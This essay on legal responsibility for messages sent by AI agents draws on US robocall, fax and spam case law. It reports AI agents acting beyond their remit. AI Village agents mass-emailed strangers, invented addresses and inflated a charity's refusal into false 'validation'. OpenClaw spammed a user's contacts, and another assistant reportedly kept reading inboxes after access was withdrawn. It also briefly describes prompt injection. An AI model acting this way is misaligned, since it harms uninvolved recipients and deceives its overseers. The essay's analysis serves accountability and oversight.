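# Overseeing messages sent by AI agents: lessons from the enforcement of robocall and bulk email rules

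## Automated calls, bulk email and AI agents that write to strangers

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, which can include writing to people. Organisations now connect AI agents to email accounts, text-messaging services and telephone lines, and the agents send customers, suppliers and strangers more messages than any employee could read. The deployer is the organisation that sets an AI agent to work and gives it this access. An unread message is one that nobody at the deployer reviewed before it was sent.

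Businesses faced the same problem of scale long before language models existed. A robocall is an automatically dialled phone call that plays a recorded or synthetic voice. Bulk email is a single message sent to many addresses. Since the 1990s, regulators and courts, especially in the United States, have had to decide who is responsible for such messages and how closely a firm must monitor those sent in its name. Their decisions are the closest existing precedent for AI agents, though AI agents differ from dialling machines in ways that matter for almost every rule.

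### The AI Village emails of December 2025

A small and unusually well-documented case involves no selling. Sage, a US non-profit, has run a public experiment called the AI Village since April 2025. Its staff give a group of AI agents, which run on models from several companies, a computer each, a Google account with Gmail, a shared chat and an open-ended goal. On 22 December 2025, they gave ten agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own page on that week, reproduces the instruction in full. The agents were to do as many kind acts as they could by the end of the week, for a variety of people, and to make them "wonderful". An act would count only if the agent got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it. The instruction also recommended pursuing many directions in parallel. It set no limit on whom the agents might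 contact, or how often.

Most of the agents turned to email. A Claude model wrote the day-by-day account on that page, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies, so its numbers are approximate. On the first day, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 thank-you emails and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. The running total of "acts" was 118 on Christmas Eve and 157 on Christmas Day, though the headline summary puts the number of emails in the hundreds. The agents were strict about verifying that emails had been sent. Under a protocol they named "Law M", they checked that Gmail displayed its "Message sent" notice and that the Sent folder had grown by one. The instruction had made appreciation the condition, but the account mentions only one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

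The best-known email went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed its history from the project's logs. At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 reported that it had found Pike's email address. It had added ".patch" to the URL of a change to Go's code on GitHub, which displays the author's email address. Six minutes later it sent Pike six paragraphs of thanks. Anders Hejlsberg, another designer of programming languages, had received a similar email half an hour before Pike, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, had received one a quarter of an hour before Pike. No person reviewed any of the three emails before they were sent.

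Pike published the email with a furious reply, in which he wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Van Rossum answered, "Stop." The programmer Dan Abramov wrote that spamming people "is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked for confirmation that the AI agents had discussed the matter. Other recipients minded less. In *Tagged for OEG Connect*, a post on the forum of the open-education association OE Global, a member reproduced the thank-you note GPT-5.2 had sent the association and treated it mainly as a curiosity, while remarking that it read as if a person had written it. Both that note and Pike's email ended with a notice that the recipient was dealing with an AI system, so disclosure alone did not prevent the anger. Willison objected that the experiment took up the time of uninvolved people, and argued that a human should decide whether to contact a stranger.

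The operators had seen mass emailing before. In October 2025, with the goal of reducing global poverty, the AI agents wrote to more than 50 charities about a benefits-screening tool they had built. In November they sent more than 120 emails promoting a puzzle game, according to AI Digest's project timeline. The staff described both episodes on 21 November in AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. Four Claude models had tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, most of which contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached a person, because the AI agents had made up most of the addresses. One charity, Heifer International, had written back twice to decline the tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other AI agents that Heifer had "validated" it, and over tens of emails the claim grew to "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

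The operators had published an account of unsolicited mass email five weeks before Christmas, but the AI agents still had working Gmail accounts and no rule against writing to strangers. This may be partly because the November post treated the emails as evidence on whether language models lie, and hardly discussed whether anyone had wanted to receive them. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, conceded in a reply to Willison that the change "probably" should have come during the poverty goal. In February 2026, his colleague Tekofsky went further in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, accepting that the team could have foreseen all of these events, though she added that the severity and exact form of a failure are hard to predict.

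As a first remedy, on 26 December the operators told the AI agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them. The agents stopped, but began preparing contributions to strangers' software projects, and within the hour the operators had to forbid those too. Willison at first thought that removing the agents' email accounts would have been a better fix. He then noticed that an agent with free use of a browser could open a webmail account elsewhere, so some instruction was necessary anyway.

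Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes a stricter arrangement that the project had in place by June 2026. An AI agent that wants to contact a person must submit the recipient and the text to staff, who approve the request only if the message should provide substantial value to the recipient. Staff added this step because the agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. If staff refuse, they tell the agent not to send the message, so the arrangement still depends on the agent obeying. Replies to people who wrote first need no approval. Binksmith also says that the agents often do not read their incoming email, which is where a complaint like van Rossum's would arrive.

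### Personal assistants that wrote without permission

The Village is a public experiment, but in 2026 comparable things happened with assistants that people had connected to their own accounts. In January Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, access to his iMessage account. It sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife and spammed other contacts at random, according to *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Boyd blamed the software, which he said its maker had released "way too early". Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, replied that the project was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people, and that the main security breaches came from users who had not read the guidelines. Each had some reason to blame the other, since Boyd had set OpenClaw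 to work and Steinberger had written it, but Boyd's wife and contacts had no part in either decision.

The evidence for a second case is thinner. In August 2026 testers of Instinct, a personal assistant then in private trials in San Francisco, complained that it had sent emails without their consent and had kept reading their inboxes after they withdrew access. The account comes from OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an AI-written summary in an incident database, which classes the event as a hazard because nobody had documented harm. Investors still backed Instinct. In September Constantin (2026) reported the new funding in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants*, and noted that since 2 August European Union rules have required systems that phone businesses, as Instinct does, to say that they are not human.

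Suppliers are making human approval optional. Anthropic's Claude can now send, answer and forward Gmail messages without asking the user each time, if the user turns that setting on. The OECD recorded the change in August in *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), when no incidents were known. Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks*, advised readers against giving Claude that much power.

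### The agencies and their rules

Two US agencies regulate unwanted messages. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive practices across most of the economy. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone and broadcast networks. Each agency has its own telemarketing rules, and the two sets overlap. The FTC also enforces the federal statute on commercial email.

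The Telemarketing Sales Rule (TSR), which the FTC issued in 1995 and has amended several times, governs sales calls to consumers. It binds both the telemarketer, who places the call, and the seller, whose goods or services the call promotes. The caller must promptly identify the seller and say that the call is a sales call, must not misrepresent the offer, and may call homes only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. The caller may not call numbers on the national Do Not Call Registry, with some exceptions, or anyone who has told that seller to stop. Prerecorded sales calls require the recipient's prior written agreement. The rule also contains a safe harbour, which excuses a violation if the firm can prove it took certain precautions. The long litigation over the satellite-television company DISH Network raised the question of how far a seller is responsible for calls that other firms placed.

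The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which the FCC implements, deals more with the technology of the call. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (2024) summarises the rules for bank examiners. Except in emergencies, callers need the recipient's prior consent to ring a mobile phone with an autodialler or an artificial or prerecorded voice, and for telemarketing that consent must generally be in writing. A recorded or artificial message must begin by identifying the business responsible. If the message is telemarketing, it must also, within two seconds of that identification, offer an automatic way to opt out. The FCC treats text messages as calls, and in 2024 it ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial, so the statute covers AI agents that speak on the telephone. It is less clear whether the autodialler rule covers agents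 that send texts, because an autodialler is equipment that uses "a random or sequential number generator", and an agent that looks up each recipient does not obviously do that. The do-not-call rules can still apply to such an agent. Recipients can sue under the TCPA themselves for $500 per violation, and up to three times that amount if the violation was wilful or knowing.

CAN-SPAM, the email statute of 2003, does not require prior consent. According to the FTC's guide for businesses, a commercial email must have accurate header information and an honest subject line, identify itself as an advertisement, give a postal address, and offer a working way to opt out, which the sender must honour within ten business days. The statute covers single commercial emails as well as bulk campaigns, including email between businesses. Each email that violates it can bring a penalty of up to $53,088. A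 company that hires another firm to send its email remains legally responsible, and the FTC tells companies to monitor what others do on their behalf. The statute's main duties apply only to commercial messages, and a message's "primary purpose" determines whether it is commercial. The email to Pike advertised no product, so CAN-SPAM probably did not apply to it.

### What a deployer can check before anything goes out

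A conventional bulk email has one text, so a person can read it once, test the opt-out link, compare the mailing list with the suppression list (the list of people whom the sender must not contact), and then know almost everything about the content of the next hundred thousand messages. The remaining errors are in the mailing list or the sending system, where proofreading the text would not catch them. For example, in April 2026 an employee of the Singapore food company Bee Cheng Hiang used an AI tool to generate code for a mass marketing email, and the mailing exposed the email addresses of nearly 100,000 customers, as AsiaOne reported in *Nearly 100,000 affected ...* (2026).

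The telemarketer has less control over human callers working from a script. It can approve the script, train the staff, and load only permitted numbers into the dialling system. But it cannot know in advance how a caller will answer an awkward question, and it finds out afterwards from recordings and complaints. Still, the script keeps most calls similar, and the caller doesn't choose whom to ring.

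An AI agent like those in AI Village chooses its recipients and writes a new message to each, so neither the list nor the wording exists when the deployer approves the campaign. At that stage, the deployer can examine the instruction, the accounts and data the agent can access, and a batch of trial messages. Trial messages are weaker evidence than they seem. AI Village observed that in the puzzle-game campaign, the content typically became inaccurate only after five to ten emails, so a supervisor who approved the first few would have seen only accurate ones. The agents' errors also spread from one to another, whereas the mistakes of separate callers are mostly independent. One agent's false claim entered the shared chat, and the others repeated it.

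Small differences in wording can even change which rules apply. CAN-SPAM exempts "transactional or relationship" messages, such as a notice about an order, from most of its requirements. The FTC illustrates the boundary with two emails that have the same subject line, "Your Account Statement". The email that opens with order details and ends with a line of advertising is most likely exempt. The one that opens with advertising is most likely a commercial message that must meet every requirement. A company that uses a fixed template decides the order of the content once, but an AI agent that writes each order update afresh could sometimes write a commercial message without anyone intending it.

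The deployer of an AI agent has one advantage over the manager of a call centre, because an email or text can be checked in full before it is sent. In the Village's approval step, a person does the checking. Ordinary software can also block any message to an address on the suppression list, whatever the AI agent has written. The comparison with human callers still holds for an AI agent that talks on the telephone, since a spoken sentence cannot be held back for inspection.

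### Why nobody can read everything

The obvious safeguard is to have a person read each message before it goes out, which is feasible for the Village. On Christmas morning, Claude Opus 4.5 was finishing an email roughly every fifteen minutes because it was clicking through Gmail's web page. At that pace, fifteen AI agents running four hours a day would produce 240 messages a day, which one staff member could read in four hours at one minute each.

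A deployer that connects an AI agent directly to a mailing service has no such brake. Suppose it sends 200,000 messages a month. At one minute each, reading them takes 3,333 hours. A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month, so the job needs 21 people who do nothing else. The general formula is

readers needed = (messages per month × minutes per message) ÷ (60 × working hours per month)

and the result depends heavily on what the reading is for. Ten seconds a message brings the number down to three or four people, but ten seconds is enough only to notice an offensive phrase or a wrong name. To find out whether Heifer International really had validated a tool, a reader would have to look something up. At five minutes a message the deployer needs 104 readers.

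Volumes of this order are plausible, although good public counts of the messages AI agents send to people are hard to find. The nearest figure is for website comments. In May 2026, AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* reported that one AI agent, a Claude Opus model, had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for AI agents. A person spending a minute on each comment would need about a year and a half of full-time work to read them.

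Call centres also handle volumes like this, but their labour costs are different. A telemarketer needs some 63 full-time callers to make 200,000 calls of three minutes each, so a few supervisors add little to the payroll. With an AI agent there are no callers to pay. Full human review would therefore be the largest labour cost of the operation, and would remove much of the reason for using an AI agent.

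Full review would also miss some bad messages. If the violation rate (the share of messages that break a rule or the deployer's own policy) is one in 200, then 1,000 of 200,000 monthly messages are violations. A reader who spends a minute on each message would see one about every three hours and twenty minutes. Even if readers caught nine out of ten, they would let 100 through every month. A deployer can have a second language model read everything at little cost, and that may well catch more. But then no person has reviewed the messages, and the deployer's legal position may depend on what its people did and knew.

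## When an organisation answers for messages it did not write

A court has to decide whose message it was before it considers what a deployer's staff knew about a message they hadn't read. American law has four ways to hold an organisation responsible for a message that none of its employees wrote. The organisation may have sent the message itself, as the statute defines sending. It may have paid or induced someone else to send it. It may have caused someone else to break a rule. Or the sender may have been its legal agent, meaning a person or firm acting on its behalf and under its control. An AI agent is not a person, so it cannot be the second person that the last three ways require.

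### Sending, procuring, causing and acting through others

CAN-SPAM places its main duties on whoever "initiates" a commercial email. Under the definition that the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona quotes in *United States of America v. Cyberheat, Inc* (2007), a person initiates an email by originating or transmitting it, or by procuring its origination or transmission. Procuring means intentionally paying or inducing "another person to initiate such a message on one's behalf". An email provider that only passes the message along does not initiate it. Several people can initiate the same email, so a company stays responsible for email it hires a firm to send.

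According to the FTC's guidance for businesses, a seller whose emails invite readers to forward them to friends may be responsible for the forwarded copies if it offers even a small inducement, such as coupons or extra sweepstakes entries. A seller that pays for referrals of any kind probably has duties under the statute.

The TSR makes it unlawful for a seller to "cause a telemarketer to engage in" forbidden calls, but does not define "cause". The TCPA has no such clause and applies to whoever initiates the call. In 2013 the FCC ruled that a seller does not generally initiate a call that an outside telemarketer places for it. The FCC reasoned that any other reading would erase the distinction between sellers and telemarketers in its own rules. The seller can still be liable under the ordinary law of agency.

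Agency law recognises several grounds for holding a principal responsible. A legal agent has actual authority when the principal has told it, expressly or by implication, to act. It has apparent authority when the principal's own conduct leads outsiders to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. A principal ratifies an act by accepting it afterwards, for example by knowingly keeping the proceeds. Employers also answer for what employees do in the course of their work, under a rule called respondeat superior. A plaintiff needs only one of these grounds. Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Moves Vicarious Liability Claims Forward*, a law firm's note on a robocall case called Bilek, reports that a single plausible theory of agency was enough for the court to revive the claim.

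### DISH Network and its order-entry retailers

The leading decision on telemarketing came in 2020 from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. DISH Network sold satellite television through its own staff, hired telemarketers and thousands of local shops. It also used about 50 "order-entry retailers", which sold by telephone nationwide, typed each order directly into DISH's computer system and earned a commission on each new customer. The federal government and four states sued DISH over illegal calls, including calls made by four of the order-entry retailers. DISH lost at trial and appealed without disputing any of the judge's findings of fact.

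The trial judge had held that DISH caused the retailers' violations simply by engaging them to sell its service. DISH replied that "cause" must exclude remote effects. Writing for the appeals court in *United States of America v. Dish Network L.L.C*, Easterbrook (2020) doubted both readings. He reasoned that hiring a contractor causes calls but not necessarily violations, and the Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids a seller to cause violations. Some retailers would also break the speed limit or steal from customers, and it would make little sense to blame DISH for that just because it had tried to sell television. The court left the meaning of "cause" open because it could decide the case on agency.

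DISH's contract with the retailers included a clause that they were not its legal agents. Easterbrook gave the clause no weight, because the substance of a relationship determines whether it is agency, whatever the parties call it. The same contract required the retailers to follow DISH's "Business Rules", which DISH could change "in its sole and absolute discretion for any reason or no reason". In the court's view, this gave DISH complete control over their performance. The retailers also held no stock of their own and resold nothing. They were therefore DISH's legal agents.

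DISH's main defence, that it had told the retailers to obey all applicable laws, also failed. A principal is liable for wrongful acts that its legal agent commits while carrying out the assigned task, and the retailers' task was to sell DISH's service by telephone. The calls also benefited DISH, and the trial judge had found that DISH knew what the retailers were doing.

In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, DISH Network described the same retailers very differently. It said they had their own premises and staff, devised their own marketing, and in many cases also sold competitors' services. Four out of thousands had broken the law on a large scale, it said, and had lied to DISH about it. The company argued that nearly every marketing contract sets performance standards, so the Seventh Circuit's test would make nearly every seller a principal,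 whereas the Fourth and Ninth Circuits would require proof of one of the recognised grounds of agency. This overstates the ruling, which also relied on the retailers' direct access to DISH's order system. But the opinion discusses control only briefly and gives little idea of how much less control DISH would have needed to have to avoid liability.

A deployer would find it even harder to deny that it controls its AI agent. It can rewrite the agent's instructions at any time, for any reason, and can switch the agent off without breaching a contract. New instructions may not have the intended effect, as the AI Village's operators found. But the Seventh Circuit relied on DISH's contractual right to control its retailers and did not require proof that the retailers always obeyed.

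### The faxes that Jerry Clark did not order

Jerry Clark ran a small business, Affordable Digital Hearing, in Terre Haute, Indiana. He hired a marketing firm known as B2B, approved the text of an advertisement, and told the firm to fax it to about 100 businesses within 20 miles. B2B sent 4,849 faxes across three states, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage. Bridgeview Health Care Center, near Chicago, received one and sued Clark on behalf of all the recipients under the TCPA, which also covers unsolicited fax advertising.

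Clark had to pay $500 to each of 32 recipients near Terre Haute, or $16,000 in total. He owed nothing for the faxes B2B had sent outside that area. At $500 each, all 4,849 faxes would have cost him about $2.4 million.

The trial judge, Maria Valdez, first decided the case under agency law. The FCC then advised another court that its fax rules make the advertiser directly liable as the "sender". Valdez accepted this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Bridgeview Health Care Center v. Jerry Clark* (2015), but reached the same result. She held that a fax still had to be sent on Clark's behalf, because otherwise an overzealous third party could expose a business to huge liability without its knowledge. She thought such strict liability would have "absurd results". To decide on whose behalf a fax was sent, she listed factors including the defendant's control over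 the sender and the content, any stated limits on the job, the defendant's approval of the final text and the recipients, and its general awareness of what was happening. Clark had approved 100 local faxes and had no reason to think that B2B would send more.

The Seventh Circuit affirmed in 2016, and the law firm Severson notes that it agreed with the lower court about strict liability. The court later applied the principle to a fax promoting the restaurant chain Olive Garden. Manatt's *Court Holds Olive Garden Not Liable for ‘Never-Ending’ Faxes* recounts Judge Ilana Rovner's observation that under strict liability a competitor could bankrupt a company by sending thousands of faxes in its name.

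The Sixth Circuit, ruling on faxes from 2005 and 2006, called the Bridgeview decision "perplexing", according to the National Law Review. The FCC's definition of a fax sender also includes anyone "whose goods or services are advertised". Read literally, those words would make Clark the sender of all 4,849 faxes.

DISH cited Bridgeview to argue that a firm can escape liability by giving proper instructions. Easterbrook answered that B2B's extra faxes fell outside its authority because Clark had ordered only 100 local faxes and did not know about the rest. Their illegality was not the reason, since the 100 faxes Clark ordered were illegal too. Clark also gained nothing from the extra faxes, because he sold nothing outside Terre Haute. On this view, a principal can protect itself by limiting the agent's task, but not by giving a general instruction to obey the law.

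### Cyberheat's affiliates

Cyberheat, an Arizona company, ran pornographic websites and paid outside promoters, called affiliates, a commission for each subscriber they brought in. The government alleged that ten of its more than 50,000 affiliates had sent 642 sexually explicit emails without the warning labels and other information the law required, and had earned $209,120 in commissions within a year. Cyberheat's terms forbade mass unsolicited email, but the company gave affiliates explicit promotional material and free web hosting, and did little to monitor how they used either.

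Cyberheat argued that it had not procured the emails because it had paid for subscribers, not for emails. CAN-SPAM's definition of "procure" does not settle the point. The Senate committee that recommended the bill wrote that a company should be responsible for email it hires others to send, unless those senders engage in "renegade behavior that the hiring company did not know about". The committee's version of "procure" covered only a company that knew, or consciously avoided knowing, how far the other party meant to comply. That knowledge requirement is missing from the definition the court quoted from the statute, and the government argued that it could obtain an injunction without proving any knowledge.

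In 2007 the judge said he would not apply the statute to an accidental violation that the company corrected immediately, but that Cyberheat could not escape liability "purely by putting on blinders". The outcome depended on how much control Cyberheat had over its affiliates and on what it knew. The parties disputed both, so he refused to give judgment for either side without a trial. In a parallel case, *United States of America v. Impulse Media Group Inc*, Lasnik (2007) likewise denied both sides' motions.

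The case against Cyberheat never went to trial. According to the FTC, the company agreed in 2008 to pay $413,000 and monitor its affiliates closely, without admitting a violation. The case is therefore weak authority, and there are two further reasons for caution. First, the judge based the company's duty of care largely on the immediate shock of unexpected pornography, which he distinguished from the harm of misleading advertising. Second, in *Affiliate Spam Liability is Fact Question*, a commentary on the ruling, law professor Goldman called the opinion "pretty garbled" on what state of mind the statute requires.

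### An AI agent that emails 4,500 strangers

Suppose a garden centre gives an AI agent access to the company mailbox and tells it to email a spring offer to 100 local customers. The agent instead collects addresses from the web and emails 4,500 strangers across the country. CAN-SPAM does not limit how many strangers a company can email. But suppose the agent, which wrote each email afresh, also left out the postal address and opt-out link that the law requires.

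If a marketing firm had done this, the garden centre could defend itself by citing Bridgeview on the limits of the firm's task and the Senate committee on renegades. Its defence would be much weaker if an employee had done it, because sending the company's email was the employee's job. An employer does not usually escape liability merely because an employee did the job in a forbidden way.

Most of the statutory language does not apply when an AI agent writes the messages. The garden centre cannot have "procured" the emails, because procuring requires another person to initiate them. For telephone calls, the TSR's ban on causing a telemarketer to break the rules would not apply either, because the company would itself be the telemarketer. Either the garden centre originated the emails itself or nobody did. They left from its mailbox and advertised its goods, so a court would probably conclude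 that it had sent them.

Under agency law, too, an organisation answers for messages its AI agent sends. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of the common law that American courts often follow, states that a computer program cannot be a legal agent. It is an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way that nobody anticipated. Strictly, then, an organisation cannot argue in its defence that an AI agent acted outside its authority, because authority is something one person gives another.

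A court could still reach a similar result by borrowing the limits of agency law by analogy, or by reading words like "on whose behalf" to require some real connection with the deployer's wishes. Valdez's factors can be applied to the garden centre without calling the AI agent anyone's legal agent. The garden centre's full control over the sender counts against it. In its favour, it had set a limit of 100, had not approved the extra recipients or the final texts, and did not know what was happening. But Clark also had no reason to expect the extra faxes, and a deployer that has read about the AI Village would have trouble claiming that it had no reason to expect extra messages.

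If courts did accept the analogy, the wording of the instruction would matter a great deal.

| Instruction to the AI agent | Closest case | Likely result by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| "Find new customers by email, and obey the law." | DISH Network | The deployer answers for the emails, because finding strangers was the task. |
| "Email this offer to these 100 customers." | Bridgeview | The deployer may escape liability for the other recipients. |
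| "Promote the shop however you like, but don't send spam." | Cyberheat | The result depends on the deployer's control and on how it reacts to complaints. |

Many real instructions resemble the first or the third, since people use AI agents partly to avoid specifying every step. The AI Village's instructions did too, and even a generous reading of Bridgeview would not have helped the Village's operators.

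If the garden centre pays an outside calling service whose AI agents ring 4,500 strangers, a second legal person is involved, and the service answers for its own AI agents. DISH Network and Bridgeview then apply to the garden centre's relationship with the service much as they did to relationships with human callers and fax senders. A deployer may therefore have a better defence when it buys the service than when it runs the same software itself. This seems hard to justify from the recipients' point of view, though they would at least have a second company to sue.

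### Does the deployer answer for everything?

The strict view can be set out as an argument:

1. The rules on commercial messages make at least one person or firm responsible for each message.
2. An AI agent is neither a person nor a firm, so it cannot be the responsible party.
3. It cannot be a legal agent either, so it has no authority to exceed.
4. The deployer chose the AI agent, gave it a goal and an account, and could have limited or stopped it.
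5. Nobody else made a choice so closely connected with the message.
6. Therefore the deployer is responsible for the message, whatever its instructions were.

One objection to the first premise is that some events are accidents for which nobody answers. The Cyberheat judge allowed for accidental violations if the company corrected them at once. Where a law requires intention, there may be many events for which nobody answers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, raised this problem at a Senate hearing on rogue AI in autumn 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ohm agreed that the actions of AI agents are not independent of their creators. But the main federal hacking statute applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer, and it is hard to find that intention in anyone when an AI agent breaks in unprompted.

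Intention matters less for the rules on messages. Under the TCPA, only the higher award depends on it, though FTC penalties require actual or implied knowledge. So for most unwanted messages, a deployer that did not intend to send them would probably pay less but still be responsible for them.

One objection to the third premise is that the reasons for limiting a principal's liability might apply even if the legal category does not. The garden centre looks about as blameless as Clark. Each gave a narrow order, and each would face a ruinous bill for messages outside that order. Easterbrook explained the limit by saying that principals do not answer for acts that "gratify an agent's desires at the principals' expense". But B2B was a separate business with its own way of working, and the recipients could in principle have sued it. An AI agent has no business or money of its own, so if the garden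 centre escaped liability, the recipients might have nobody to sue.

The garden centre could also have easily prevented the error by setting its mailing software to accept only the 100 addresses, whereas Clark could hardly have restricted B2B's fax machines. This is the best reason for treating the two cases differently, and it doesn't depend on the word "tool".

The fifth premise is the weakest. In an attack known as prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or an incoming email, and an AI agent that reads them may follow them. If a competitor used this method to make the garden centre's AI agent email 4,500 people, the competitor would have made the decisive choice, much as in Judge Rovner's example of the malicious faxes. The deployer might still be at fault for carelessly leaving the AI agent exposed, but that would not make the deployer the sender. A faulty product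 raises a similar difficulty, and in the dispute between Chris Boyd and the creator of OpenClaw, either or both could have been right.

Given these exceptions, the argument supports a strong presumption against the deployer, which is a weaker claim than its conclusion. The presumption seems hard to rebut when an AI agent simply exceeded its instructions.

### Ferguson, California and Air Canada

Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, holds something close to the strict view. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to describing AI agents in human terms, which he saw as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they had caused. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he argued, we would not ask what to do about the tool. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he also said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law should be tried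 before Congress writes new laws.

Ferguson's sentence describes a tool that does what its user told it to do, so it does not quite cover the garden centre's AI agent, which did something else. He probably meant it more broadly. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, described the warning as holding human operators accountable for rogue AI. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan concludes from this that companies will need records of who authorised each task, with what permissions and limits. Such a record would prove that the garden centre had ordered only 100 emails. If the AI agent is merely a tool, though, the record would be evidence of good faith but not a defence.

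Remarks at an event do not bind a court. In October, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules, but that experts warned US law might not cover rogue AI agents and members of Congress were drafting bills.

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In a California lawsuit, the garden centre could not defend itself by saying that the AI agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen 4,500 emails, or that the developer was partly to blame. The statute probably cannot determine the defences to a federal claim,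 such as one under the TCPA.

The best-known ruling on the question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly said that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It rejected that idea and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

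Moffatt supports the view that a deployer cannot treat its own software as a separate party. It is less useful for the garden centre case. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which depends on a duty of care towards a customer who reasonably relied on what the company told them. Strangers who receive unwanted email have usually not relied on anything the sender told them. The chatbot was also doing the job Air Canada had given it, answering customers' questions, and only the answer was wrong. Decisions of a small-claims tribunal do not bind other courts, even in British Columbia.

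### Whether the toolmaker answers as well

If an AI agent is a tool, its maker might share the blame for what the deployer does with it. The FTC used a version of this theory against Rytr, which sells an AI writing service. It alleged in 2024 that Rytr had given users the means to produce fake consumer reviews, and Rytr accepted an order not to sell any service for generating reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that the mere possibility of fraud does not make a general-purpose tool illegal.

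In December 2025, under its chair, Ferguson, the FTC set the order aside. DiResta (2026), a lawyer, explains the agency's reasons in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. The original complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know that users would break the law with the product. The FTC concluded that there had been no violation, and that the order therefore burdened innovation without benefiting consumers.

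In both the Rytr decision and the remark about tools, Ferguson put responsibility on the person who uses the software, which leaves the deployer with more of it. The argument against this division is that the maker may be the only party able to fix the fault. A garden centre cannot retrain a language model that tends to exceed its instructions. It can only restrict the model's access or stop using it.

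The FTC still investigates developers. In autumn 2026 it opened an investigation that covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* describes it as an industry-wide inquiry into dangers to consumers. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it reportedly concerns the safety controls on AI agents and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments, including the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation need not contradict Rytr, because OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face as well as having built them, so on Ferguson's view it was the user of the tool.

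A developer that only supplies the software faces two more definite risks, one of which comes from its own advertising. In a case against Air AI, the FTC alleged that the company made unsupported claims about how its products performed and what buyers could earn with them. The proposed order includes an $18 million judgment. By the same reasoning, a supplier that promises an AI agent will contact only approved recipients could be liable to its customers if the promise is false.

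The other risk comes from the TSR's ban on giving "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that the recipient is breaking the rule. A claim under this ban failed against DISH because the Seventh Circuit held that DISH could not be liable for assisting its own legal agents, whose calls the law already treated as DISH's. A separate company that supplies AI agents for telephone sales cannot use that defence. It avoids this risk only as long as it neither knows that its customers are breaking the rule nor deliberately avoids finding out.

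## What counts as knowing about messages nobody read

Under the TCPA, what a caller knew affects only whether a judge may triple the damages. The FTC Act, which the FTC uses to enforce the TSR, lets a court impose civil penalties only on a firm that had "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and broke the rule. A deployer whose staff never read a message will naturally say it had neither kind of knowledge.

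Actual knowledge means that someone at the firm was aware of the fact, and a court may infer that awareness from circumstantial evidence. Knowledge fairly implied is what the firm should have concluded from the circumstances. Imputed knowledge is what the law treats a principal as knowing because its legal agent knew it. Conscious avoidance means deliberately not finding out what one has reason to suspect, and courts often treat it as knowledge.

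Ratification by silence can itself make a firm liable. A principal that knows of an act and keeps the proceeds may ratify it by not objecting.

### DISH's plea of ignorance

DISH told the Seventh Circuit that it lacked the knowledge the FTC Act requires because it had not known of each call its order-entry retailers placed, or that the law would hold it responsible for those calls. It also said it had misunderstood the exception for existing customers, which let a firm call customers on the Do Not Call Registry for 18 months after their last payment.

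Easterbrook rejected the first reason because the law treats a principal as knowing what its legal agent knows. The retailers knew that they were making millions of calls to win customers for DISH, so DISH knew it too. On this reasoning, it does not matter whether anyone at DISH could have identified a single call.

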